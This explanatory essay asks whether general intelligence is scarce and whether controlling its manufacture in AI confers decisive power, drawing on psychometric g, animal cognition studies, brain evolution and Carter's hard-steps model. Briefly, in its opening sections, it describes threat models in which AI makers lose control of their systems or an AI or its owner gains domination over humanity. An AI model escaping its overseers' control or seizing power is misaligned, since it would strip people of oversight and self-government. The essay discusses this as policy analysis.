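# How scarce general intelligence is, and whether controlling its production confers decisive power

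## What do "scarce intelligence" and "decisive power" mean?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including new ones. Humans seem to have more of it than any other animal, and they also control most of the Earth. Some researchers, company leaders and strategists infer from this that whoever manufactures general intelligence, in the form of artificial intelligence (AI), will hold power over everyone else.

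The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that humans owe their dominant position to brain capabilities that other animals lack. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, they too could become extremely powerful, and humanity's fate would depend on them as the gorillas' fate now depends on humans.

Bostrom was concerned with the machine itself, but politicians more often have its owner in mind. Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over the research that improves AI, so that a small lead widens by itself. They expect the leader then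 to use its AI for weapons and military operations, until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself.

The argument rests on five claims:

1. General intelligence is rare.
2. General intelligence is what gave humans power over other species.
3. People can manufacture general intelligence.
4. A few actors can control its manufacture.
5. That control converts into decisive power.

### Why the claims are separate

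Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the next. Muscle power is common among animals, yet the steam engine still changed the balance of power between countries by supplying mechanical power in bulk. General intelligence could likewise be common in nature and still be decisive once someone mass-produces it. It could also be rare but impossible to monopolise. People invented writing independently only a few times, but none of its inventors managed to keep it from neighbouring societies.

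So the rarity of intelligence in nature matters less to the conclusion than it first appears. It makes the human case look striking, and it is weak evidence that intelligence is hard to build, which would keep the number of builders small. But evolution and engineers work by different methods, so something that was hard to evolve may be easy to engineer.

The comparison with gorillas also needs care when applied to governments. Humans are dominant as a species, though they often fight one another. The conclusion is about some people gaining power over others by owning machines, which requires that the owners can make the machines do what they want. Amadori and colleagues say this is where the dominance doctrine differs from what they call the extinction doctrine. Believers in both expect AI to be enormously powerful, but those who hold the extinction doctrine think its makers will lose control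 of it. Believers in a third, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work without letting anyone dominate everyone else.

### What "general intelligence" can mean

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which restates Bostrom's reasoning as numbered propositions, objects that he never defines intelligence in a way that could be quantified. *NSF Workshop Report* (Gogola, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of researchers who study animals from flies to macaques. It reports no agreed definition of intelligence either, and mentions an earlier collection of at least 71 definitions.

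The oldest sense of "general intelligence" still in use is statistical. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between children's results on six school measures. A correlation of 1 means a child's standing on one measure determines their standing on the other, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
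|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | | | | | |
| French | 0.83 | – | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every number is positive. Children who did well in classics tended to do well in French, and even telling musical pitches apart went along with mathematics. The factor called g condenses this pattern into one score per child. One common way to compute it, principal component analysis, starts by rescaling each measure so that its average is 0 and its spread (standard deviation) is 1. The analyst then looks for the weighted total of the six scores that spreads the children out as far as possible:

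g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆

Each z is a child's rescaled score and each w is a weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the spread. Measures that correlate with most of the others get larger weights, so classics counts for more than music.

If every pair of K tests had the same positive correlation r, g would account for a share (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of all the variation in scores. With six unrelated tests the share would be a sixth, which is what any one of the tests would account for alone. Spearman's correlations average 0.61, so the share for his six tests is 68 per cent, and the full calculation on his table gives almost the same figure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a share of 40 to 60 per cent for human test batteries generally.

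Because the recipe starts from differences between individuals, g only places people relative to one another. If everyone reasoned equally well there would be no g to compute, though nobody would be any less able. It follows that g among humans cannot show how far humans stand above chimpanzees, or whether general intelligence is rare in nature. (Researchers who compare whole species compute a separate factor, written G.)

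A large g also doesn't prove that the mind has a single general mechanism. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson pointed out that scores will correlate anyway if each test draws on many small, independent abilities and different tests share some of them. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, a regularity in the data, from psychological g, a supposed cause of it. The regularity is about as well established as anything in psychology, but its cause is still disputed.

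A different sense of intelligence concerns what an agent can get done, not how it compares with other test-takers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition applies to a crow or a computer program as well as a person, and Gogola and colleagues adopt it for that kind of comparison. It is also the closest sense to the one the argument about power relies on, but it needs careful handling because money, tools and allies also help people achieve goals. If these count as part of intelligence, "intelligence gives power" becomes true by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, want to keep capability and power separate for a related reason. They think human power comes from using tools and not from raw intelligence.

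The most demanding sense of general intelligence is human-like, open-ended reasoning that can take on almost any problem. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public dispute over whether even humans have it. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that human intelligence is specialised and only feels general. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

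Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite. Magnus Carlsen looks good at chess because we compare him with other humans, but ordinary computers beat him easily. Hassabis finds it more telling that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, invented chess and airliners at all.

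LeCun's side has the stronger case if "general" means "good at every possible problem". But human power over gorillas and other species depended on the problems that actually came up, and humans could solve far more of those. LeCun also objects that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate, which applies to Bostrom's version of the argument. This objection is weaker when a human owns the AI, because the owner may want to dominate even if the AI does not.

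### Does intelligence lie on one scale?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that minds cannot be ranked from less to more intelligent. Talk of machines "surpassing" human intelligence assumes that they can. The two understand general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but point out that there are enormously many goals and environments, and that every way of weighting them is arbitrary. For any formula that yields an overall score, someone can write another that is about as plausible but yields a very different score.

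IQ tests do not solve the problem. At best, skill at their puzzles correlates with some wider ability in humans, so beating the average human on such a test does not show that a language model has that ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks but prone on others to errors that few people would make.

A single score leaves out less when abilities are closely correlated, as they are among AI models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations from a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, all with results on its twelve main benchmarks (standardised tests for AI). Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance, more than g usually does in human test scores.

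Some of that is progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Zhu also left a benchmark out of the analysis and then predicted models' scores on it. Three factors predicted the scores slightly better than one with the best-fitting linear methods, but one factor did better with tree-based methods.

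Krakauer ran a similar analysis period by period on four benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent once models trained for step-by-step reasoning appeared. The 64 per cent figure is based on only four models, so it is at most suggestive.

People also chose these benchmarks largely to test tasks they care about, so the benchmarks cover a small part of the space that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. A single scale seems a fair summary of how current AI models differ from one another. It is much less suitable for comparing a model with a person, and even less so for comparing one with an octopus.

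The argument about power does not depend on a single scale of intelligence. A producer whose AI excelled at weapons design and computer intrusion would be just as dangerous if that AI could not do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry. But without such a scale, we cannot infer from high marks on some tests that an AI is superior at everything, or assume that machines will overtake humans at a single moment.

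### What "scarce" can mean

A trait can be scarce because it seldom evolves or because few species have it, and it can be scarce in one sense but not the other. Powered flight evolved only four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, yet hundreds of thousands of species fly today. Scarcity can also mean that ability is uneven among people, which is the kind that g describes. In economics, something is scarce when it costs a lot relative to the demand for it.

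How rare general intelligence is in nature depends heavily on how it is defined. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina show that if generality means only that an organism adjusts to its circumstances, it is ancient and requires little, and even bryozoans, which are tiny colonial animals, have it. If it means holding a representation of the world that the animal can put to many different uses, fewer animals have it, though octopuses may well be among them. These features do not always occur together either. In studies of grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexible behaviour varied independently of problem-solving ability and brain size. Animal experiments can therefore test the claim that general intelligence is rare only if the claim specifies which of these abilities it covers.

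For a manufacturer, though, the economic sense of scarcity is what matters. Aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, but it sold as a precious metal until electrolysis, introduced in 1886, made it cheap enough for saucepans. Manufacturing general intelligence would likewise tend to end its scarcity, and a producer would keep its leverage only while customers wanted more than anyone else could supply. Two of the five claims are therefore in some tension, because the easier general intelligence is to manufacture, the harder it should be for a few actors to control its manufacture.

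### What would make power decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter condition, requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. Under both definitions, whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An actor that could wreck civilisation only by perishing with it would not have achieved domination.

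Wealth falls well short of this. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times more productive. He also thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to seize everyone else's. Market power, the ability to charge more than competition would allow, has the same weakness, because it lasts only as long as governments enforce the firm's contracts and don't break it up.

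A temporary lead is a separate case. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a few bombs on Soviet cities, followed by quick resupply, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

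Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect a lead in AI to reinforce itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it may not, because progress may come in steps too small for any one of them to be decisive, and rivals may catch up by stealing the leader's models. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that AI would confer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

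All of this concerns power over other states, which can exist without power over one's own society, and vice versa. Generals who seize a country in a coup may rule it completely without gaining any influence abroad. Conversely, KatjaGrace remarked that even if the United States had used its bombs to dominate the world, any small group involved would have found it hard to dominate it themselves. Amadori and colleagues likewise doubt that a state which "wins" an AI race could count on domestic stability.

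The distinction matters more for AI than it did for the bomb, which a government built and owned. Private companies build the leading AI models, and in *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes them as increasingly rivalling states in power and reach. A company or faction that used AI to escape the control of its own country's courts, voters and soldiers would hold decisive power over the people living there. It could do this without defeating a foreign army, and it would still lack a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

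## Do other animals have general intelligence?

One long-standing view is that animal minds are bundles of specialised mechanisms ("modules"), each evolved to solve one recurring problem. For example, a bird that stores food can have an excellent memory for its hiding places without being clever in other ways. Digging wasps follow a fixed series of actions when they measure the hole for a larva and its prey, and if interrupted they have to start again.

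Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, argue that rodents and primates have general intelligence in addition to such modules. They define it as the ability to reason and behave flexibly. Part of their evidence is that individual mice or monkeys that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so researchers can compute a g factor for them as they do for people. The rest is that some species outperform others on many abilities at once.

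They also warn that a quick, automatic skill is not always a module. People first solve equations by slow reasoning and later do it without much thought. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. Animals with the same general ability could therefore look like different specialists after practising different things.

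### Test batteries

Mice provide the strongest evidence for g in animals. Louis Matzel and his collaborators gave them five learning tasks. The mice had to associate a cue with an unpleasant event, act in time to avoid one, learn a route through a maze, pick out the odour that led to food, and find a platform in a pool of water. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report that in several of these experiments the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance in performance. Other studies that used the same tasks found lower figures, and the lowest that Burkart and colleagues list is 27 per cent.

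The mouse factor also behaves as one would expect of intelligence. Mice with high scores were better at ignoring distracting cues and at working out by exclusion what a new item meant. Training mice's working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, raised their g. Matzel's group also took 21 other measurements of 43 mice, such as running speed, balance and reactions to stress. Neither physical fitness nor fearfulness explained g, although mice with high g explored more. Drugs that reduced anxiety also made mice explore more, but did not improve their scores. However, an experiment with 60 mice and a different set of tasks found no evidence of the factor.

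Studies of primates are fewer and smaller. In 30 rhesus macaques, one factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance across six measures of memory and learning. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009) reports a general factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, across 11 tests of self-control, memory, quantity judgement and other abilities. It reports no separate factors for narrower abilities.

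The chimpanzee results conflict. One team gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children the same 15 tasks and found no general factor in either group. Since a general factor is well established in humans, its absence in the children suggests that the tests or the analysis may have been at fault. A second team gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks, most of them the same, and found a general factor. The factor changed little when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later, and genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it.

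The largest dog study in the review by Burkart and colleagues tested 68 border collies on finding their way around barriers, following a person's pointing finger and choosing between different quantities. A model with a general factor fitted the dogs' scores, but the factor explained only 17 per cent of the variance.

Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons. The birds had to learn which picture of an animal went with which picture of food, adjust when the experimenters switched which of two coloured circles earned a reward, remember a colour for up to eight seconds, and peck a circle as soon as it lit up. Some of the correlations between their scores were negative. With reaction time included, the analysis produced two factors, which accounted for 36 and 32 per cent of the variance. Without it, the first factor accounted for 44 to 45 per cent, and every measure contributed positively, though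 the picture task contributed little.

The researchers had a reason to drop reaction time, because their apparatus could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. But the general factor appeared only after they removed this task, one of four, which makes it weak evidence, especially as two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task.

### Negative and weak results

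In 2021, Aellen and colleagues reported no evidence of general intelligence in wild-caught cleaner fish, reef fish that eat parasites off other fish. *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf, 2023) reanalysed the scores on four tasks and found a general factor, but it accounted for only 19 per cent of the variance.

Song sparrows are an exception among birds. Their scores produced two factors, and performance on some tasks was unrelated to the first. Flaim and Blaisdell suspect the tests were unreliable, because individual sparrows performed inconsistently from one year to the next.

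Studies of other birds lend some support to that suspicion. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, pheasants learned several very similar tasks in which one colour led to food and another did not, but a pheasant's performance on one task was mostly a poor predictor of its performance on the next. *No evidence for cross-contextual consistency in spatial cognition or behavioral flexibility* reports that, in up to 32 wild great tits, two tests of spatial ability did not correlate with each other, and neither did two tests of flexibility. If tests of the same supposed ability don't correlate, there is little reason to expect tests of different abilities to do so.

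Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, pooled 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), compared with 0.61 for Spearman's schoolchildren. Poirier and colleagues conclude that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

### Why weak correlations produce a large factor

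An average correlation of 0.185 is nearly the same result as a factor that accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in mice. For K tests that all correlate at r, the factor's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, the formula that gave 68 per cent for Spearman's six measures. For five tests with r = 0.185 it gives (1 + 4 × 0.185)/5, or 35 per cent. Five uncorrelated tests would still give 20 per cent, so more than half of that 35 per cent would be there without any general ability. The ends of Poirier and colleagues' confidence interval correspond to 27 and 43 per cent, almost exactly the range reported in studies with the standard mouse battery.

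The formula also shows why similar percentages in mice and people can mislead. Human IQ tests usually contain 11 to 17 measures. For one component to account for 40 per cent of the variance, the average correlation between measures has to be about 0.35 if there are 12 measures, but only 0.25 if there are five.

Running the formula backwards gives the average correlation implied by each published percentage. This is an upper limit, because unequal correlations make the first component larger.

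| Animals | Number tested | Measures | First component | Share if tests were unrelated | Highest possible average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice (largest sample) | 241 | 5 | 38% | 20% | 0.23 |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 17% | 0.38 |
| Bowerbirds, first study | 21 | 6 | 27.5% | 17% | 0.13 |
| Bowerbirds, second study | 11 | 6 | 44% | 17% | 0.33 |
| New Zealand robins | 20 | 6 | 34% | 17% | 0.21 |
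| Pigeons, with reaction time | 22 | 5 | 36% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 22 | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 0.25–0.27 |

*Wild psychometrics* reports that most of the correlations between the robins' six tasks were weak and statistically non-significant, yet the first component accounted for over a third of the variance. Dropping reaction time from the pigeon data raised the first component's share by eight or nine percentage points, but five of those points come from having four measures instead of five.

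The 19 per cent figure for cleaner fish does not fit in the table because it comes from factor analysis, which excludes variation specific to each test. If all the correlations between tests are equal, the factor's share of the variance equals that correlation, r. A share of 19 per cent therefore implies correlations of around 0.19, about the same as the average across animals. The two teams that analysed the fish disagree more about whether correlations this low count as general intelligence than about the numbers.

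### Small samples

Most of these experiments were too small to settle the question. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues estimated the power of the studies behind 28 meta-analytical papers on how animals learn, remember and make decisions. The average was 17 per cent, so a typical study would miss a real effect about five times out of six. The average fell to 9 per cent after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of striking results to get published more easily.

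Low power also distorts the positive findings, because a small study usually reaches statistical significance only when chance has inflated the effect. Mizuno and colleagues calculate that significant results in the field exaggerate the true effect nearly threefold on average, or nearly eightfold if their correction is right.

With 20 animals, a test battery has about a one in eight chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.185 between two tests. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 230 animals, and only the sample of 241 mice in the table is that large. A failure to find g in fish or sparrows is therefore weak evidence that they lack it. Yet *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 84 per cent of the titles it examined presented non-significant results as "No Effect".

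Chance can also create a factor. If 20 animals took five unrelated tests, accidental correlations would typically raise the first component's share of the variance from 20 per cent to about a third. Some tests would usually count negatively towards such a component, so finding that every test counts positively is stronger evidence of a general factor than finding a large component.

Unreliable tests have the opposite effect and make correlations look weaker than they are. If scores on each test correlate at only 0.5 when the same animals take it twice, a true correlation of 0.37 between two abilities would appear as 0.185. The average correlation that Poirier and colleagues found may therefore be too low because the tests are unreliable, or too high because of publication bias. A general factor probably exists in many species, but we can't tell from the data how strong it is.

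### Comparing whole species

Researchers can also give each species a single score on each of several abilities and look for a factor, called G, that the scores have in common. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined results from 24 kinds of primate on nine types of laboratory problem, such as reaching around obstacles and using tools. Great apes outperformed all the others. Simon Reader and colleagues instead counted published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variance.

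If G explains 65 per cent of the variance in five measures, the average correlation between them can be as high as 0.56, which is far above the usual figure for individual animals and close to Spearman's figure. G is also higher in species with larger brains. But the share of variance it explains depends heavily on which species researchers include. A sample that runs from lemurs to gorillas will produce a larger G than one made up of closely related monkeys, because the species differ more.

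Neither G nor g implies the other, because a pattern among species averages can be absent or even reversed among individuals. Larger mammal species tend to live longer than smaller ones, for example, but larger dog breeds die younger. If apes were good at both memory and tool use and lemurs were bad at both, that would produce G. But within each species, the individuals with the best memories might be no better than the others at using tools, in which case there would be no g. Conversely, healthier animals might do better on every test, which would produce g within each species even if the differences between species followed no common pattern.

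*General Intelligence in Another Primate* therefore treats correlations across species as insufficient evidence that other primates share the causes of human g. Studies that analyse individuals from several species together have not provided the missing evidence. One such study, with 99 animals from seven primate species and 17 tasks, found neither g nor G. Burkart and colleagues attribute this to noise in individual animals' scores and to the similarity of some of the species. That is plausible, but the evidence for G still comes entirely from species averages.

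### Is general intelligence a trait or an abstraction?

Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, accept that the correlations exist but deny that they reveal anything about how minds evolved. In their view general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and several ordinary causes could produce the same pattern:

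- Observers see more of every behaviour in species that live in large groups, because there are more animals to watch. Counts of innovation and deception would then rise together.
- Ways of life come in packages. Primates that eat leaves tend to live in smaller groups, travel less and use fewer tools, so separate adaptations to diet and to company would still correlate.
- Species with good depth perception and nimble hands may do better on many tests at once.

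Burkart and colleagues reply that biased counts could not explain why G correlates with brain size and self-control. Across 11 kinds of primate, the G that Deaner's team had calculated accounted for about two thirds of the variation in self-control, which other researchers had measured separately. This answers the point about group size well, because both sets of data came from experiments rather than sightings in the wild. It is a weaker answer to the point about eyes and hands, because the experiments also required animals to look and reach.

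Barton and Barrett (2025) take that last objection further in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, arguing that psychologists cannot isolate pure intelligence from an animal's senses and movements. One of the self-control tests in Burkart's comparison is also a classic test for human babies. An experimenter hides an object several times in one place, then moves it to another in plain view, and young babies keep searching the first place. Yet a baby who fails can succeed with weights attached to its arms, or when standing instead of sitting. This suggests that the test measures more than what the baby has in mind.

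Octopuses are an even harder case, because most of their neurons are in their arms, and an arm goes on exploring in complex ways after amputation. Barton and Barrett doubt that it is useful to ask how much intelligence an octopus has compared with an ape. They think "intelligence" is a human-centred abstraction, not a capacity that different lineages could each acquire. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, see the field moving away from ranking animals on a ladder with human-like abilities at the top.

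This is a strong argument against ranking distantly related species on a single scale, but a weaker one against the idea that many animals can solve new problems. Barton and Barrett don't object to calling an octopus's behaviour intelligent. If intelligence means achieving goals in many environments, as Legg and Hutter define it, two animals can both have it without sharing any mechanism.

Burkart and colleagues answer the charge that g is only a statistic by arguing that it could evolve even if several processes jointly produce it, since natural selection can favour animals in which those processes work well together. They agree that a factor alone proves little and needs support from outside the test battery. One test they propose is to teach animals a solution in one setting and see whether those with high g are better at applying it in another. When they wrote, nobody had done this in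 rodents or primates, although this test comes closest to measuring what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence.

In a commentary published with Burkart's article, Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea offer a simpler explanation for many of the results. Most animal tests require the subject to learn by trial and error which cue leads to food. An animal that forms associations quickly will do well on all of them, whether or not it can reason.

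In *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) analysed three learning tasks in two groups of 20 to 30 bees, one trained on colours and the other on odours. A single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in the colour group and 52 per cent in the odour group. But the factor is hardly distinguishable from speed of simple learning, because its correlation with the simplest task, learning which of two stimuli earned sugar, was 0.94 for colours and almost 1 for odours.

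It is also unclear how much g helps animals in the wild. Human g predicts school results, job performance and health, but Leadbeater and Thornton cite a review in which 70 per cent of studies found no link between an animal's performance on a cognitive test and its survival, breeding or other measures of biological success. Male bowerbirds with high g had more success with mates in one study but not in another. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that, in a wild bird species, birds with higher general performance were less successful at raising young. Small samples could explain why many studies found no link, but there is little evidence so far that smarter animals generally do better than others of their species.

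### What animals do beyond test batteries

The most impressive evidence that animals have flexible minds comes from experiments on particular abilities. New Caledonian crows select tools that they will need later. Scrub jays adjust their search for food according to what they encountered, where, and when. Great apes look towards the place where a person who is mistaken about an object's location will search for it. Barton and Barrett point out that researchers still disagree about what explains this behaviour. A crow may imagine its future needs, or it may have learned something simpler that leads to the same choice.

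Long sequences of actions raise the same difficulty. An animal can learn such a sequence one step at a time, if each step becomes rewarding because it leads to the next. A chimpanzee that positions a nut and then hammers it could therefore seem to follow a plan without having one. Leadbeater and Thornton note that this process would also explain how gulls learn to open bags of crisps.

Bees can learn a rule that adding up rewards cannot explain. In one of the three honeybee tasks, either of two stimuli earned sugar when it appeared alone, but the two together did not. A bee that only added up its rewards would find the pair most attractive, so to succeed it has to treat the pair as different from its parts. This does not show that a bee could transfer the rule to other stimuli. Van Horik and Lea report that pigeons consistently rely on association in problems that people tend to solve by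 finding a rule. Someone who has found the rule can apply it immediately to new examples.

The ability to learn flexibly enough to cope with new problems appears in distantly related animals, including birds and mammals, whose large brains evolved separately. If general intelligence means this ability, it is not rare. The case for rarity is much stronger if it means open-ended reasoning.

Simple tests do not show the human advantage very well. On problems about space, quantities and causes, the 106 chimpanzees did about as well as the two-year-olds. Humans differ more clearly from other animals in handling precise sequences. An animal that meets A, then B, then C may remember the order roughly, because the memory of C is freshest and that of A has faded most. This is enough for many purposes, but not for telling "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" a week later. Exact order is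 hard to learn, since even ten items can occur in more than three million orders. According to Leadbeater and Thornton, the evidence that other animals represent sequences faithfully is poor.

Humans use this ability in language, proofs, recipes and computer programs. They can put familiar elements into an order that nobody has used before, work out what would follow, and explain it to someone else. The same person can do this for chess, tax law and knitting, and no experiment has yet shown another animal with close to that range.

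## How hard was it for general intelligence to evolve?

In convergent evolution, a trait evolves separately in several lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Such a trait probably was not very hard to evolve from where those lineages started. Crows and apes both solve new problems flexibly, which looks like convergence unless they inherited the ability from their last common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. We can't examine that ancestor's brain to find out whether it had the ability.

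### Bird and mammal brains

Mammals rely on the neocortex for reasoning. It is a sheet of neurons arranged in six layers, and birds have nothing that looks like it. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes a long dispute about what birds have instead. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that a part of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge has circuits much like those of the neocortex, and he concluded that birds and mammals inherited these circuits from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that they did not, because the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, a region that all vertebrate brains have.

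Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues), compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, some neurons receive sensory information from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and pass it to neurons that combine it. Those neurons then pass it to a third group, which sends the result to other parts of the brain.

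The researchers injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, then compared the order in which neurons formed with the known order in mice. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, but other neurons form before them in the mouse neocortex. The last neurons to form in the mouse combine information, whereas the last to form in the chick's ridge never join the circuit. The circuit also develops in a different place, as Puelles had found. The part of the pallium that forms it in birds mostly forms the amygdala and an area for smell in mammals. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mammalian order and another that develops in the bird order.

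Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, had similar patterns of gene activity in chicks and mice, but the excitatory neurons that form the circuit itself mostly did not.

This points to separate origins because inherited structures tend to keep growing the way they did in the ancestor. The cerebellum, for example, forms in the same sequence in mammals, birds and reptiles. Some biologists reject that reasoning and count cells as inherited from a common ancestor if their gene activity matches, wherever they grow. But *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports that two regions of the chicken brain start in different places and later develop similar gene activity, so neurons can evidently come to resemble each other without a common origin.

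Bird and mammal brain circuits did not evolve entirely separately. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* reports that birds and mammals share much of the DNA code that switches genes on and off in inhibitory neurons. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately but from a forelimb that both had inherited. Experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was, while Onur Güntürkün thought the findings were closer to Karten's view.

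None of these studies examined a crow or an ape. Chicks, mice and geckos all have the circuit, so it can't be what makes crows clever. But the studies suggest that even the wiring that the cleverest birds and mammals depend on probably evolved separately in the two groups.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses unscrew jars, escape from tanks and carry shells to use as shields. Unlike apes and crows, most octopuses live alone and die within a few years. There may be no answer to whether an octopus is as intelligent as a crow, for the reasons Barton and Barrett give, but either way, animals can evolve flexible problem-solving by several routes, at least once they have neurons.

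### Technological intelligence appeared once

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that the kind of intelligence that builds radio telescopes must be very improbable, because only one of Earth's roughly 50 billion species had evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that if there are enough different paths to such intelligence, evolution can be likely to take one of them even if each is unlikely (exchange recounted in Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*).

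Mayr's figure makes the odds look worse than they are, because most of those species were never candidates. Mosses, for example, have no brain to improve. The first species to succeed may also prevent others from following. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our ancestors then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals.

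That would explain why no second technological species has appeared since humans did, but not why none appeared earlier, even though animals with complex brains had existed for a very long time. The best remaining evidence is how long it took for a technological species to evolve.

### Carter's hard-steps model

Life on Earth took around four billion years to produce a species that does science. The brightening Sun will probably make the planet unfit for complex life in roughly another billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time evolution took is similar to the Sun's lifetime, although nothing obvious connects the two.

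Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like Earth if the planet stayed habitable indefinitely. If it typically took much less time than stars last, we should expect to be on a young Earth. If it took about as long as stars last, the match would be a coincidence. If it took much longer, most planets would never produce intelligent life, and the few that did would usually produce it late in their habitable period. Carter chose this last explanation because it predicts intelligence appearing late, as it did on Earth, without requiring a coincidence.

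Carter attributed the long delay before intelligence evolved to a small number of hard steps, which are evolutionary changes so improbable that the expected wait for each one is longer than the planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) illustrates the idea with a die. Two sixes in a row are likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

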